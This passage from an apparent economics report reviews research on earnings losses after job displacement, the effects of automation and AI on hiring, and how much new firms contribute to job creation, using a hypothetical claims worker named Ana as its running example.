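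They also looked at people who had changed jobs before. If some people are simply slow to find work, those who took a long time once should take a long time again. But the correlation between the lengths of their two job gaps was only 0.014. This is good evidence that slowness to find work is not a permanent trait, though it doesn't rule out a problem that arose between the two job changes, such as an illness or an outdated skill.

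Another of their comparisons is less convincing. People who left healthy firms show the same pattern as people who left shrinking ones, which Fallick and colleagues take as a sign that joblessness itself lowers earnings. But someone who leaves a healthy firm and starts elsewhere the same month has usually moved to a better job. These people would do better than those with a long gap even if the gap did no harm.

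It is also unclear how a few months without work would lower earnings long after reemployment. Skills are unlikely to fade that fast, and a worker whose skills had faded should recover them after a year or two back at work. Workers might run out of savings and accept offers they would have refused earlier. Employers might treat a gap as a warning sign, or make better offers to people who still have a job.

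Some studies, including German research from 2016 cited by Schmieder and colleagues, have found that longer joblessness reduces later wages. Schmieder and colleagues' own estimates suggest that about half of the link between joblessness and lower pay comes from taking jobs at lower-paying employers. Joblessness itself therefore probably lowers later pay somewhat, but comparing people who find work quickly with people who find it slowly probably overstates the effect.

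### A minority with very large losses

In 2000, a West German firm that installed and repaired heating and air conditioning closed. Hanushek and colleagues followed 30 of its workers. Three years after the closure, these workers were earning on average about €18,000 a year less than expected, a loss equal to 38% of their old pay. Few of them had losses close to that average. Roughly a third suffered sharp losses immediately, and many others lost almost nothing.

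Hanushek and colleagues estimated the earnings loss of each of 15,500 workers whose employers closed between 2000 and 2005. They matched each worker with up to 20 people of the same sex, education, industry and occupation whose firms had stayed open and whose earlier earnings had followed a similar path. They then weighted these people's earnings so that the total tracked the displaced worker's earnings before the closure as closely as possible. This weighted total, called a synthetic control, represents what the worker would have earned if the firm had survived. Any one estimate could be badly wrong, since pay can change for many reasons besides a closure, but errors in both directions should partly cancel out across thousands of workers.

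The average worker lost 1.26 years of earnings over the five years after the closure. The most common loss was only 0.28 years, or a little over three months of pay. About 23% of workers earned more than their synthetic control.

Hanushek and colleagues conclude in their summary that most workers recover quickly, but their detailed results are less encouraging. When they divided the workers into ten equal groups by the size of their loss, average earnings did not return to their earlier path during the five years in any of the six groups with the largest losses. A minority with catastrophic losses raises the average loss, but some lasting loss was still common.

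Some of the catastrophic losses may not be real, because the German records do not cover the self-employed or civil servants, and the study counts people who disappear from the records as earning nothing. A displaced engineer who started a successful company would appear among the worst-hit workers.

It is hard to predict which workers will lose the most. Workers without vocational training or a degree lost 1.9 years of earnings on average, compared with 0.8 for university graduates, but losses varied greatly within each group. Age, sex, education, citizenship, occupation, town and former employer together explain only 17% of the variation in losses, although they explain about 70% of the variation in the synthetic controls' earnings.

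Workers differed more clearly in how they moved after the closure. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) compares the quarter of workers with the smallest losses, called adjusters, with the quarter with the largest, called casualties. Adjusters changed industry, occupation and often region right after the closure, then settled down. Casualties eventually made about as many changes, but later, and they kept moving from one unstable job to another.

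Adjusters also went to slightly better-paying firms and earned well above the average there. Casualties went to lower-paying firms and earned less than most of their new colleagues. The best and worst outcomes therefore differ in both the employer's general pay level and the worker's pay relative to colleagues. The difference in relative pay may reflect how well the worker and firm matched.

The study sorted people by outcome, and those who changed occupation quickly may have done so because they had a good offer. A worker without such an offer could change occupation in the first month and still end up with low earnings. The study therefore doesn't show that displaced workers should change occupation as fast as possible.

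### What new firms would need to offer

Suppose an insurer closes its claims department in January, and new firms create a job for every one of its workers by the following January. A count of jobs would show no shortfall. But in the US data, workers who waited a year or more for a new job were earning at least $12,000 a year less than expected six years later. Even if the wait caused only half of that loss, each worker would be losing at least $6,000 a year because of it.

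Companies founded after the layoffs may therefore start hiring too late to prevent much of the earnings loss. The Census Bureau projects how many business applicants will start a payroll within four quarters, and Fallick and colleagues found the largest losses among workers who went four quarters without work. Young firms that are already hiring when the layoffs happen could help more, especially if workers get enough notice to apply before their last day.

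Pay also depends on the kind of job. A startup that builds software for disputed insurance claims might pay Ana extra because she has handled thousands of them. A startup that hires her to answer customers' calls will probably pay her the same as anyone else who answers its calls, even if it pays its staff well in general. Employment statistics would count the two jobs the same way, although only the first pays for the experience that made her valuable to the insurer. If AI can now settle most disputed claims, few firms of any age may be willing to pay for that experience.

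## Job loss caused by technology, and the evidence on AI so far

When an insurer goes bankrupt after bad investments, its claims staff lose their jobs, but other insurers can still use their skills. If an insurer instead cuts claims jobs because AI can settle most claims, its competitors can buy similar software and may be making the same cuts. A worker like Ana then loses part of the value of her skill at every employer, including any new firm that might hire her.

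Layoff records rarely show what role technology played, so economists have had to infer it from job advertisements, company accounts and the decline of particular occupations.

### Jobs that come to require new skills

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used nearly all U.S. online job vacancies to measure how quickly each occupation's demand for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017. They then linked these measurements to the federal survey of displaced workers, which records people's occupation and pay before and after they lost a job.

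An early version of the study, in Braxton (2020), *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics*, uses marketing managers as an example. In 2017, employers advertising the job commonly asked for Salesforce or Google Analytics skills, which rarely appeared in advertisements in 2010. A good manager whose company used neither might not qualify for the same job elsewhere.

The main comparison is a single equation:

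Δ ln(earnings)ᵢₒ = α + βΔzₒ + ΓXᵢ + εᵢₒ

- Δ ln(earnings)ᵢₒ is the change in log earnings between the job that worker i lost in occupation o and the worker's current job.
- α sets the general level of the change.
- Δzₒ is the growth in the share of occupation o's vacancies that ask for computer or software skills. One unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations differ.
- ΓXᵢ adjusts for characteristics such as age, education and time in the old job.
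- εᵢₒ is everything else that affected the worker's pay.

Braxton and Taska (2022) report in their *Online Appendix* that displaced workers lost about 3.5% more of their earnings for each standard deviation of growth in software requirements (β ≈ −0.035). They were also 14.6 percentage points more likely to end up in a lower-paying occupation, as about a third of all displaced workers in the sample did.

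Braxton and Taska explain this with a simple model in which people can stay in an existing job without learning the new technology. Not having the skill hurts them only when that job ends, because new jobs in the occupation require it.

Suppose 100 people lose jobs that paid $70,000. Sixty of them can use the new software and find jobs in the same occupation at $77,000. The other 40 have to move to an occupation that pays $50,000. Average pay falls by $3,800, although most of the group gets a raise. With these wages, the average falls whenever more than about a quarter of the workers cannot use the software.

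The data fit this account fairly well. Pay grew faster in the occupations whose software requirements rose most, and those occupations didn't shrink on average. In the early version of the study, displaced workers from the fastest-changing fifth of occupations lost nearly 19% if they changed occupation and just over 3% if they stayed. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, also finds that the cost of job loss falls almost entirely on people who change occupation.

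That seems to conflict with the evidence from the German plant closures, where the workers who recovered best had changed occupation quickly. But which occupation workers move into probably matters more than whether they move. For example, a claims processor who becomes an insurance analyst will probably earn more than one who becomes a receptionist.

Workers unemployed for seven weeks or less lost as much from rising software requirements as those unemployed for longer, so they had probably fallen behind before they lost their jobs. The effect was also about the same for workers under and over 45, and for those with more and less education.

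These estimates cover people who had lost a job within the past three years and found another, so they cannot show whether technology explains as much of the loss a decade later. They also describe occupations that changed without shrinking. The economist Sarah Bana found that workers displaced from shrinking occupations were out of work significantly longer than those displaced from other occupations, and earned less once they had a job.

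### Dutch firms that automate

Firms in a Dutch national survey must report what they pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) links these reports to the pay records of the firms' workers from 2000 to 2016.

Bessen and colleagues looked for years in which a firm's automation spending, relative to its total costs, was at least three times its usual level. About 29% of the 35,567 firms had such a year. They followed workers who had already been at their firm for at least three years by then.

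Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that automated with workers at firms that would automate five or more years later, matching the two groups by industry, year and earlier income. Workers at firms that never automated would have made a poor comparison group, because those firms tend to grow more slowly.

Workers at automating firms earned 1% less than expected in the year of the investment, and the gap grew steadily to 3% four years later. The five annual losses add up to 10% of a year's pay, or about €4,000. In the published version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), the total is 9%. Unemployment and other benefits offset only about 15% of the loss.

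This loss is much smaller than the losses after a mass layoff, but it is an average over everyone at the firm, most of whom kept their jobs. If automation pushed out one worker in ten and those workers bore the whole loss, each would have lost about 90% of a year's pay over the five years.

The losses came from time out of work. Workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days without a job over five years, and their daily wages barely changed. Bessen and colleagues conclude that automation, unlike a mass layoff, does not leave lasting damage to wages. The average daily wage is not enough to support that conclusion, because it could hide pay cuts among the workers who left. If 5% of the workers left and took a 10% pay cut, the average would fall by only half a percent, and raises for those who stayed could offset that drop.

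Dutch firms also shed workers slowly. In the fifth year, 12.5% of the remaining workers left automating firms, versus 8.8% in the comparison group. Permanent contracts make dismissals expensive in the Netherlands, so American firms might shed workers faster.

Investment in ordinary computers caused no such losses. This fits Braxton and Taska's finding that workers in occupations with fast-rising software requirements were no more likely to be displaced. Computers seem to have hurt workers mainly by reducing what they could earn after losing a job for some other reason. Automation also eliminated some jobs. Generative AI could have either effect, depending on whether a company uses it to help its claims staff or to replace them.

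### Four decades of technological displacement

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6 to 7% of US workers over the next decade. To study how earlier technologies affected people's careers, its economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels tracked more than 20,000 Americans in two groups of the National Longitudinal Surveys, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Workers displaced by technology also took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their initial pay cut was more than 3% larger.

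If the earnings of people who were never displaced grew by 30% over the decade, those figures would mean growth of about 20% for workers displaced by technology and 25% for other displaced workers. Starting from $60,000, the three groups would reach $78,000, $72,000 and $75,000. (CNN's account, Wallace's *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, describes the 10 points as a gap in the level of earnings, but the sentence Lichtenberg quotes from Goldman's note is about growth.)

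In this example, the workers displaced by technology end up about 8% behind those who never lost a job. Ten to 20 years after a mass layoff, men in the Social Security records were still losing more than that, 10 to 20%. These figures don't show that losing a job to technology is less harmful than a mass layoff, because the layoff studies follow people who had held their jobs for years, while Goldman's sample includes people with shorter tenure, who lost less. A more useful comparison is within Goldman's data, where workers displaced by technology did worse than other displaced workers.

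Even that comparison is rough, because it classifies people by occupation. Mei and Rindels identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven falls in employment in each decade since 1980, and treated people who lost jobs in them as displaced by technology. A travel agent whose employer went bankrupt because of fraud could therefore count as displaced by technology, while a bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with software could count as an ordinary displaced worker if employment in bookkeeping as a whole was steady. These errors would probably make the two groups look more alike than they are. But an occupation can shrink because of both technology and foreign competition, so some of the 5 points may be due to the competition.

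The losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupations more easily and moved into more analytical work. Braxton and Taska found no such advantage for younger or better-educated workers, but they measured pay within three years of the job loss. Young workers may lose as much pay as older workers at first but recover faster.

Recessions made the effects of displacement by technology worse. Workers displaced by technology during a recession were unemployed about three weeks longer than other displaced workers, and their risk of becoming unemployed again rose by five percentage points.

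### AI and hiring since 2022

So far, the clearest sign of AI in US employment data is a fall in hiring of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and found no widespread job displacement through June 2026. Employment at the firms in the data had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

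Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three fifths. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap.

Most of the decline comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

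Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes higher borrowing costs a less likely explanation.

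The study is also less informative about new firms. Its main sample contains only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so it leaves out any company founded after ChatGPT's release. The researchers get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new business formation, so the data could miss jobs that young people found at AI startups.

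National data also suggest that the main problem is hiring. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined the government's monthly household survey with measures of how much of each occupation's work AI could do and how often employers in each industry ask for AI skills. People with high scores on both measures lose their jobs less often than other workers and have a lower unemployment rate. Since large language models arrived, though, their chances of finding a job when unemployed have fallen more than other people's, while their chances of losing a job have changed about as much as everyone else's.

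Ahn and Carollo estimate that this has raised the natural rate of unemployment (the rate when the economy is neither weak nor overheating) by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 340,000 people in a workforce of about 170 million. The estimate is very uncertain, and job finding among the most exposed workers has recently shown signs of recovery.

Weak hiring could matter as much to someone like Ana as widespread layoffs. People who spend a long time between jobs tend to earn less for years afterward, so if AI slows hiring, it could make a layoff more costly even if it didn't cause the layoff.

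Other researchers have found little or no effect. Ahn and Carollo cite 2025 work by the Budget Lab at Yale and the Economic Innovation Group, neither of which found a relationship between AI exposure and recent changes in employment. A 2025 analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis did find some evidence that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations. The studies that found no relationship make a large effect in 2025 unlikely, but they provide little evidence about 2026. They are also compatible with the Stanford results, because a sharp fall in employment among workers in their early twenties barely changes an occupation's total employment.

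This evidence is harder to reconcile with this year's layoff announcements, in which employers attributed more than a fifth of the cuts to AI. However, announced cuts are only a small part of all job losses, and employers choose which reason to give. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to say it is becoming more efficient.

### People who were never hired

Suppose an insurer normally hires 50 trainee claims processors a year to replace people who retire or leave. In 2024 it buys an AI system and stops hiring. Three years later it has 150 fewer employees without having displaced anyone.

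Estimates of the cost of displacement leave out those 150 missing workers. The federal survey counts only people who lost a job, and mass-layoff studies need an earlier wage for comparison. A graduate who wanted to be a claims trainee but works in a shop instead has neither. To estimate the loss, researchers would have to compare the graduate's wages with those of similar people who finished school a few years earlier, or who trained for work that AI has not affected.

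A low count of workers displaced by AI could therefore mean that AI has had little effect, or that it has affected people who did not already have jobs. The Stanford data point to the second explanation for at least some occupations.

If large companies stop taking trainees, displaced workers will also have to compete with more graduates for jobs at new firms. A 23-year-old who expected to start at $45,000 may gladly accept a salary that would be a large pay cut for Ana.

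### Who can adapt, and whether retraining helps

Ahn and Carollo describe an index by Manning and Aguirre (2026) that measures how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Manning and Aguirre found that many of the workers most exposed to AI also have a high capacity to adapt. That makes sense if exposure is high in well-paid office jobs, and it fits the smaller losses Goldman found among college graduates and city dwellers.

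But an occupation's score is a poor predictor of how any one worker will fare. In the German plant closures, workers' occupations and other characteristics explained little of the variation in their losses. Past experience also cannot show how easily a software developer would find work if thousands of others were looking at the same time.

A worker's prospects also depend on which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), as summarized by Ahn and Carollo, distinguish tasks that need expertise from those that don't. If AI takes over the expert part of claims work, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and wages fall. Ana could find another claims job fairly easily, but at lower pay. If AI takes over the simple part, there are fewer jobs but they pay better, and Ana could match her old salary only if she had the expertise they require.

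Retraining seems to help somewhat. In Goldman's data, people who took a vocational or technical program within three years of displacement had about two percentage points more wage growth over the following decade. That is only a fifth of the gap between workers displaced by technology and those never displaced. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. These differences may overstate the benefit of retraining, because people who enroll are probably more motivated than those who don't, and more able to take the time.

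Government support for retraining makes more sense when technology is changing what jobs require. In *Technological Change and Insuring Job Loss* (2025), Braxton and Taska use a model of the economy to find the best mix of unemployment benefits and retraining subsidies, and conclude that the United States should increase both. In the early version, from Braxton's dissertation, the best policy covered 30% of the cost of retraining. When the model left out technological change, the best subsidy was zero, because most workers could eventually return to similar jobs with the skills they already had. The model's estimate of how much retraining raises pay comes from displaced workers who attended community colleges in Washington State, so the recommended subsidy would change if courses for AI-exposed workers raised pay by a different amount.

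Companies can also retrain workers instead of laying them off. In a 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which Ahn and Carollo cite, firms were more likely to retrain workers in AI-exposed occupations than to dismiss them. Ahn and Carollo also find in their own data that exposed workers who keep their jobs have been changing what they do at work more often since large language models arrived. These workers can learn the new tools while earning their usual salary, but displaced workers have to learn without that income or find an employer willing to train them.

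What displaced workers should train for is also less clear than it used to be. In earlier decades, according to Mei and Rindels, retrained workers tended to move into more abstract jobs that complemented computers. Those jobs were safer because computers could not do them. Generative AI can do a growing share of this abstract work, so a claims processor who spends two years training as a data analyst may enter another occupation that AI is changing.

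## How many jobs new firms create

Startups employ only about 3% of American private-sector workers but account for almost 20% of the jobs that opening and growing employers add each year, according to *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010). Closures eliminate about half of startups' initial jobs within five years, but the surviving firms grow enough that a typical year's startups still employ about 80% as many people after five years as they did at first.

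### Firm size and firm age

US presidents from Ronald Reagan to Barack Obama credited small businesses with creating most of the country's new jobs. Early research supported this claim, but its data included little or no information about firms' ages.

Haltiwanger and colleagues had data on both the size and age of firms. They used the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database, which follows every private, non-farm workplace with at least one paid employee and identifies the firm that owns it. Their main analysis covers 1992 to 2005 and includes more than 70 million observations, each of one firm in one year. They also removed the effect of takeovers from their measure of growth. If a supermarket chain buys a store and keeps all 50 of its staff, those jobs do not count as growth for the chain.

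An ordinary percentage cannot describe the growth of a new firm, because it would require dividing by zero. The study therefore divides the change in employment by the average of the two years:

g = (Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁) / X, where X = ½(Eₜ + Eₜ₋₁)

- Eₜ is employment in March of this year.
- Eₜ₋₁ is employment in March of last year.
- X is the average of the two.

The new bakery in the invented town went from 0 to 8 jobs, so its growth rate is 8/4, or 2. Every new firm has a rate of 2, and every firm that closes has a rate of −2. The town's software firm went from 20 to 26 jobs, a rate of 6/23, or 0.26. If it shrank back to 20 the next year, its rate would be −0.26, and the two rates would cancel out. In ordinary percentages, the same changes would be a 30% rise followed by a 23% fall.

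The average of the four growth rates, weighted by X, equals the growth rate of the whole town. X is 90 for the factory, 23 for the software firm, 4 for the bakery and 5 for the supermarket branch, for a total of 122. The weighted average is 4/122, or 3.3%.

Sorting firms by size is harder because their size can change from year to year. If a café alternates between four and six employees and researchers sort it by its size at the start of each year, it gains two jobs as a firm with one to four employees, then loses two as a firm with five to nine. After ten years the café has added no jobs, but tiny firms appear to grow and slightly larger ones appear to shrink. Economists call this regression to the mean. Haltiwanger and colleagues preferred to sort firms by their average size over each pair of consecutive years, which keeps the café in the five-to-nine group throughout.

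The choice of size measure can turn a job gain into a loss. In 2005, existing firms with one to four employees gained about 179,000 jobs when sorted by starting size but lost about 994,000 when sorted by average size.

To separate size from age, Haltiwanger and colleagues divided firms into eight size groups and nine age groups, then estimated the average growth of each combination:

gᵢₜ = Σₛ Σₐ βₛₐDˢᵃᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

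- gᵢₜ is the growth rate of firm i in year t.
- Dˢᵃᵢₜ is 1 if the firm belongs to size group s and age group a, and 0 otherwise.
- βₛₐ is the average growth of firms in that combination, with larger firms counting for more.
- εᵢₜ is how far the firm's growth differs from that average.

They then averaged the βₛₐ for each size group across ages, using the age mix of the whole economy as weights. Suppose young firms of every size grow by 10% a year and old ones shrink by 2%. If half of the jobs at small firms but only 5% of the jobs at large firms are at young ones, small firms grow by 4% on average and large firms shrink by 1.4%. This gap comes entirely from the difference in age mix, so it disappears when both groups are weighted by the same mix.

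Real data show a similar pattern. Before any adjustment for age, firms that started the year with one to four employees grew 15.2 percentage points faster than firms with 500 or more. The advantage was 3.3 points for firms with five to nine employees and 1.7 points for those with 10 to 19. Sorting firms by average size instead of starting size made the small firms' advantage much smaller, and also adjusting for age eliminated it. With both changes, larger firms grew faster, up to a size of about 500 employees. When firms were sorted by starting size and adjusted for age, those with one to four employees still grew faster than the largest firms, but those with 5 to 499 grew more slowly.

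Startups explain most of this. Every startup scores 2 by definition and nearly all are small, which raises the average for small firms. Among firms that already existed, adjusting for age made much less difference.

### Do startups create all net new jobs?

From 1980 to 2010, private employers created an average of 16.3 million jobs a year, and their net gain averaged 1.4 million a year. Startups created 2.9 million a year, according to *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2014).

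| Annual average, 1980–2010 | All private employers | Startups | Startups' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross job creation | 16.3 million | 2.9 million | 18% |
| Job destruction | 14.9 million | 0 | 0% |
| Net job creation | 1.4 million | 2.9 million | 207% |

(Startups' share of gross job creation is closer to 20% when jobs that a firm shifts between its own branches do not count.)

The last row is the basis for the popular claim that startups create all net new jobs. The 207% figure suggests a problem with that claim, because no group can create more than 100% of the new jobs. In the invented town, which gained 4 jobs, the bakery accounts for 200% of net job creation, the supermarket branch for 250%, the software firm for 150% and the factory for −500%, so each of the three growing employers could claim to have created all the town's net new jobs.

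A startup also has no earlier jobs to lose. In a hypothetical economy where 100 firms open every year, each employs ten people and each closes after exactly three years, startups add 1,000 jobs a year and older firms lose 1,000. Startups therefore appear to be the only source of job growth, even though total employment never changes.

Decker and colleagues raise both objections themselves. They answer the second by following startups beyond their first year and subtracting the jobs those firms later lose. In the United States, most of the original employment remains after five years, whereas none would remain after three in the imaginary economy.

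### One year's startups, five years later

If a year's startups begin with 1,000 jobs, closures eliminate about 500 of them by the fifth year. The surviving firms add about 300, which brings total employment to about 80% of its starting level.

The estimates vary a little. Haltiwanger and colleagues put the jobs lost to closures at 47% in one part of their paper and about 40% in another. They put the fall in total employment at 16%. Decker and colleagues' data run to 2011, so they include the Great Recession, when more young firms struggled.

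Figures for 2005 give a rough picture of the intervening years. They cover firms of different ages in one year, not one group of firms over time, but they can stand in for such a group if each year's startups begin with about the same number of jobs:

| Firm age in 2005 | Net change in jobs | Running total | Share of first-year jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | +3,518,000 | 3,518,000 | 100% |
| 1 year | −189,000 | 3,330,000 | 95% |
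| 2 years | −178,000 | 3,151,000 | 90% |
| 3 years | −151,000 | 3,000,000 | 85% |
| 4 years | −74,000 | 2,926,000 | 83% |
| 5 years | −103,000 | 2,823,000 | 80% |

Even after subtracting the losses of firms aged one to five, young firms added 2.8 million jobs in 2005, while the whole private sector gained 2.5 million. Over the longer period, the equivalent figure is 80% of 2.9 million, or 2.3 million, which is also well above the average net gain of 1.4 million. The accounting objection is correct about the first year, but it does not explain the large gains that remain after later losses are subtracted.

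Firms at least 26 years old also gained about 417,000 jobs in 2005, so new firms are not the only ones that grow.

The Census Bureau's March snapshots also leave out startups that open and close between two Marches. Haltiwanger and colleagues checked payroll records that include these short-lived firms and found that they account for only about 5% of startups' total payroll. These firms' share of startup jobs is probably somewhat higher, since a firm that closes after three months pays each worker for only three months.

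### What would happen without new firms

Even a correct count of jobs by firm age doesn't measure how many jobs would exist without startups. If a new bakery hires eight people and takes customers from an older bakery, which then lays off six, the count records eight jobs created at the new firm and six lost at the old one. Without the new bakery, the town would have only two fewer jobs.

Fewer firms open during and after a recession, and *Firm age and job creation in the US* reports that older firms do not make up for the missing startups, so overall hiring is lower. That suggests startups add at least some jobs that would not otherwise exist. But older firms have little reason to expand in a recession, so they might fill more of the gap in a healthy economy.

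Young firms, including each year's startups, hold up better in recessions than older firms. According to *Firm age and job creation in the US*, firms up to ten years old had a net gain in jobs in the recessions of 1990 and 2001, and a net loss only in the 2007–2009 recession. They lost 0.4 million jobs in 2009, while older firms lost 5.8 million in their worst year of that recession. But in an average year startups add more jobs than the net gain for all young firms, so existing young firms were probably losing jobs even in the milder recessions. If AI layoffs came during a slump like that of 2009, young firms would not come close to replacing the jobs lost elsewhere.

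Older firms also offer openings for displaced workers. Existing firms create 13.4 million jobs a year (total gross job creation minus the startups' 2.9 million), including about as many at their new branches as startups create. Firms more than ten years old with more than 500 employees account for almost 40% of gross job creation, but also almost 40% of job destruction, so many of their openings appear while other large firms are cutting staff.

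*Firm age and job creation in the US* reports that researchers have confirmed the relationship between firm size, firm age and job growth in many other countries, which is good reason to expect young firms to matter for job growth in Europe too. But the detailed statistics the review describes come out regularly only for the United States, and evidence from elsewhere comes from separate research projects, so we can't assume that European startups would keep 80% of their jobs.

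### A few firms supply most of the growth

Most startups close within ten years, and most survivors stay small. Decker and colleagues found that the median surviving young firm, weighted by employment, grows little or not at all. Average growth is much higher because a few firms grow very fast.

Suppose 100 startups open with six employees each, or 600 jobs in total. Five years later, 50 have closed, 45 still have six employees, and five have grown to 42 employees each. The surviving firms employ 480 people, 80% of the original number. Without the five fast-growing firms, only 270 jobs would remain.

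If AI let those five firms serve the same customers with half the staff, total employment would be 375 instead of 480. The numbers of startups and closures would stay the same, so neither would reflect the difference.

Firms of any age that expand by more than 25% in a year make up about 15% of all firms and account for about 50% of gross job creation. These fast-growing firms are disproportionately young. Together with startups, they account for about 70% of gross job creation in a typical year.

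Surviving firms grow fastest soon after they open. From 1992 to 2005, those aged one or two grew by an average of 11.8% a year, compared with 4.5% at ages three and four and 0.7% at 16 or older. Among the one- and two-year-old firms, those with one to four employees grew by 6.7%, while those with 50 to 99 grew by 14.9%. A young firm that has already reached a moderate size is therefore a better prospect for further hiring than one with only a few employees.

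Many owners of young and small businesses started them for reasons such as flexible hours and had no ambition to grow quickly, according to research by Hurst and Pugsley cited by Decker and colleagues. The economist Antoinette Schoar distinguishes "subsistence" entrepreneurs, who create work for themselves and perhaps a few relatives, from "transformational" ones, who set out to innovate and expand. A policy that doubles the number of subsistence businesses could help many people earn a living without creating many openings for someone like Ana.

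Every major industry has the same mixture of closures and rapid growth. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that new firms account for a larger share of employment in services and trade than in manufacturing, and that surviving young service firms grow especially fast. Displaced office workers may therefore have more new firms to apply to than displaced factory workers, unless AI reduces the number of people those firms need.

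### The long decline in startups

New firms became a smaller part of the US economy between the late 1980s and the Great Recession. The figures below come from Decker and colleagues, who define young firms as those up to five years old:

| | Late 1980s | Just before the Great Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Startups as a share of all firms | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Young firms as a share of all firms | 47% | 39% |
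| Young firms' share of employment | 18.9% | 13.4% |
| Young firms' share of gross job creation | 39% | 33% |
| Gross job creation as a share of employment | 18.9% | 15.8% |
| Job destruction as a share of employment | 16.1% | 13.4% |

During the recession, startups fell below 8% of all firms. Their average size stayed about the same in the Census Bureau's data and fell in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data, so they did not make up for their smaller share by being larger.

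Young firms create and destroy jobs at higher rates than older ones, so an economy with fewer young firms has lower rates of both. Decker and colleagues estimate that the aging of American firms explains 32% of the decline in the job creation rate and 20% of the decline in the job destruction rate. The shift from manufacturing to services should have raised both rates, since service firms open, close and change size more often. Most of the decline occurred within groups of firms of the same age, size and industry, and Decker and colleagues do not identify its cause.

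The expansion of national retail chains explains part of young firms' decline. Single-store firms' share of US retail activity fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997. But young firms lost share in every major sector. *Firm age and job creation in the US* lists globalization, technological change and regulation as possible causes, but says that few studies have tested them.

The decline had some benefit for workers, because job destruction fell almost as much as job creation and a smaller share of jobs disappeared each year. But AI could raise job destruction again without bringing back the young firms. In the late 1980s, employers eliminated 16% of jobs a year, but young firms employed nearly one worker in five. By the mid-2000s, young firms employed fewer than one in seven.

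The main figures on jobs by firm age cover almost none of the period since generative AI arrived. The Census Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025) announced figures through 2023. Because the Bureau counts jobs each March, those figures end about four months after the release of ChatGPT. For later periods, researchers have to rely on business applications.

### The surge in business applications

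Americans have filed an average of 84% more business applications per month in the 2020s than in the 2010s, according to a calculation by Dane Stangler of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, cited by Duprey. Monthly applications rose from 385,555 in January 2025 to 575,501 in July 2026, then fell to 501,609 in October.

The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) breaks the applications down by how likely they are to lead to hiring:

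| June 2026 | Number | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 531,423 | 100% |
| "High-propensity" applications | 149,714 | 28% |
| Applications with planned wages | 35,695 | 6.7% |
| Projected employers within one year | 29,741 | 5.6% |
| Projected employers within two years | 41,042 | 7.7% |

An application has planned wages if the founder gives a date for first paying staff. The much broader high-propensity group also includes corporations, applicants who say they are hiring, and applicants in industries where businesses often become employers, such as restaurants and health care.

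"High-propensity" is a relative term. Even if every projected employer came from that group, only about 20% of its members would have a payroll within a year and 27% within two years. A reported 15% increase in "likely employers" may therefore include many businesses that will never employ anyone.

The surge is also concentrated among people who don't plan to hire. Axios reports that total applications in 2025 were about 66% above their pre-pandemic level, while applications with planned wages had fallen back to their pre-pandemic level. In 2026, total applications have risen further and those with planned wages have declined.

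*Application Accepted* (O'Trakoun, 2026) cites an analysis by Chen Yeh, a colleague of O'Trakoun's at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, who found that the earlier, pandemic-related surge in applications contributed to more workplace openings and job creation. The current increase, however, includes fewer founders who intend to create jobs.

Businesses without employees were already common. Haltiwanger and colleagues counted about 6 million firms with employees in a typical year and more than 15 million businesses without any. Some one-person businesses eventually hire. The Census Bureau expects the number of employers among June's applicants to grow by 38% between the first and second years, but even then more than nine in ten applicants would have no employees.

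Most applicants are starting businesses outside technology. In June, retail had 97,096 business applications, professional services 82,990 and construction 48,933. The information sector, which includes software publishers, had 12,999, about 2% of the total. A displaced programmer or claims processor would find few suitable jobs at most of these businesses, even if all of them hired.

The Census Bureau's projections could also be too high. They come from a model that estimates how likely each application is to lead to a payroll, and the Bureau knows the one-year outcomes only for applications filed through December 2022. The model therefore relies on data about founders who applied before generative AI was widely available. If founders today use AI for work they would once have hired someone to do, fewer of them will become employers than the model predicts.

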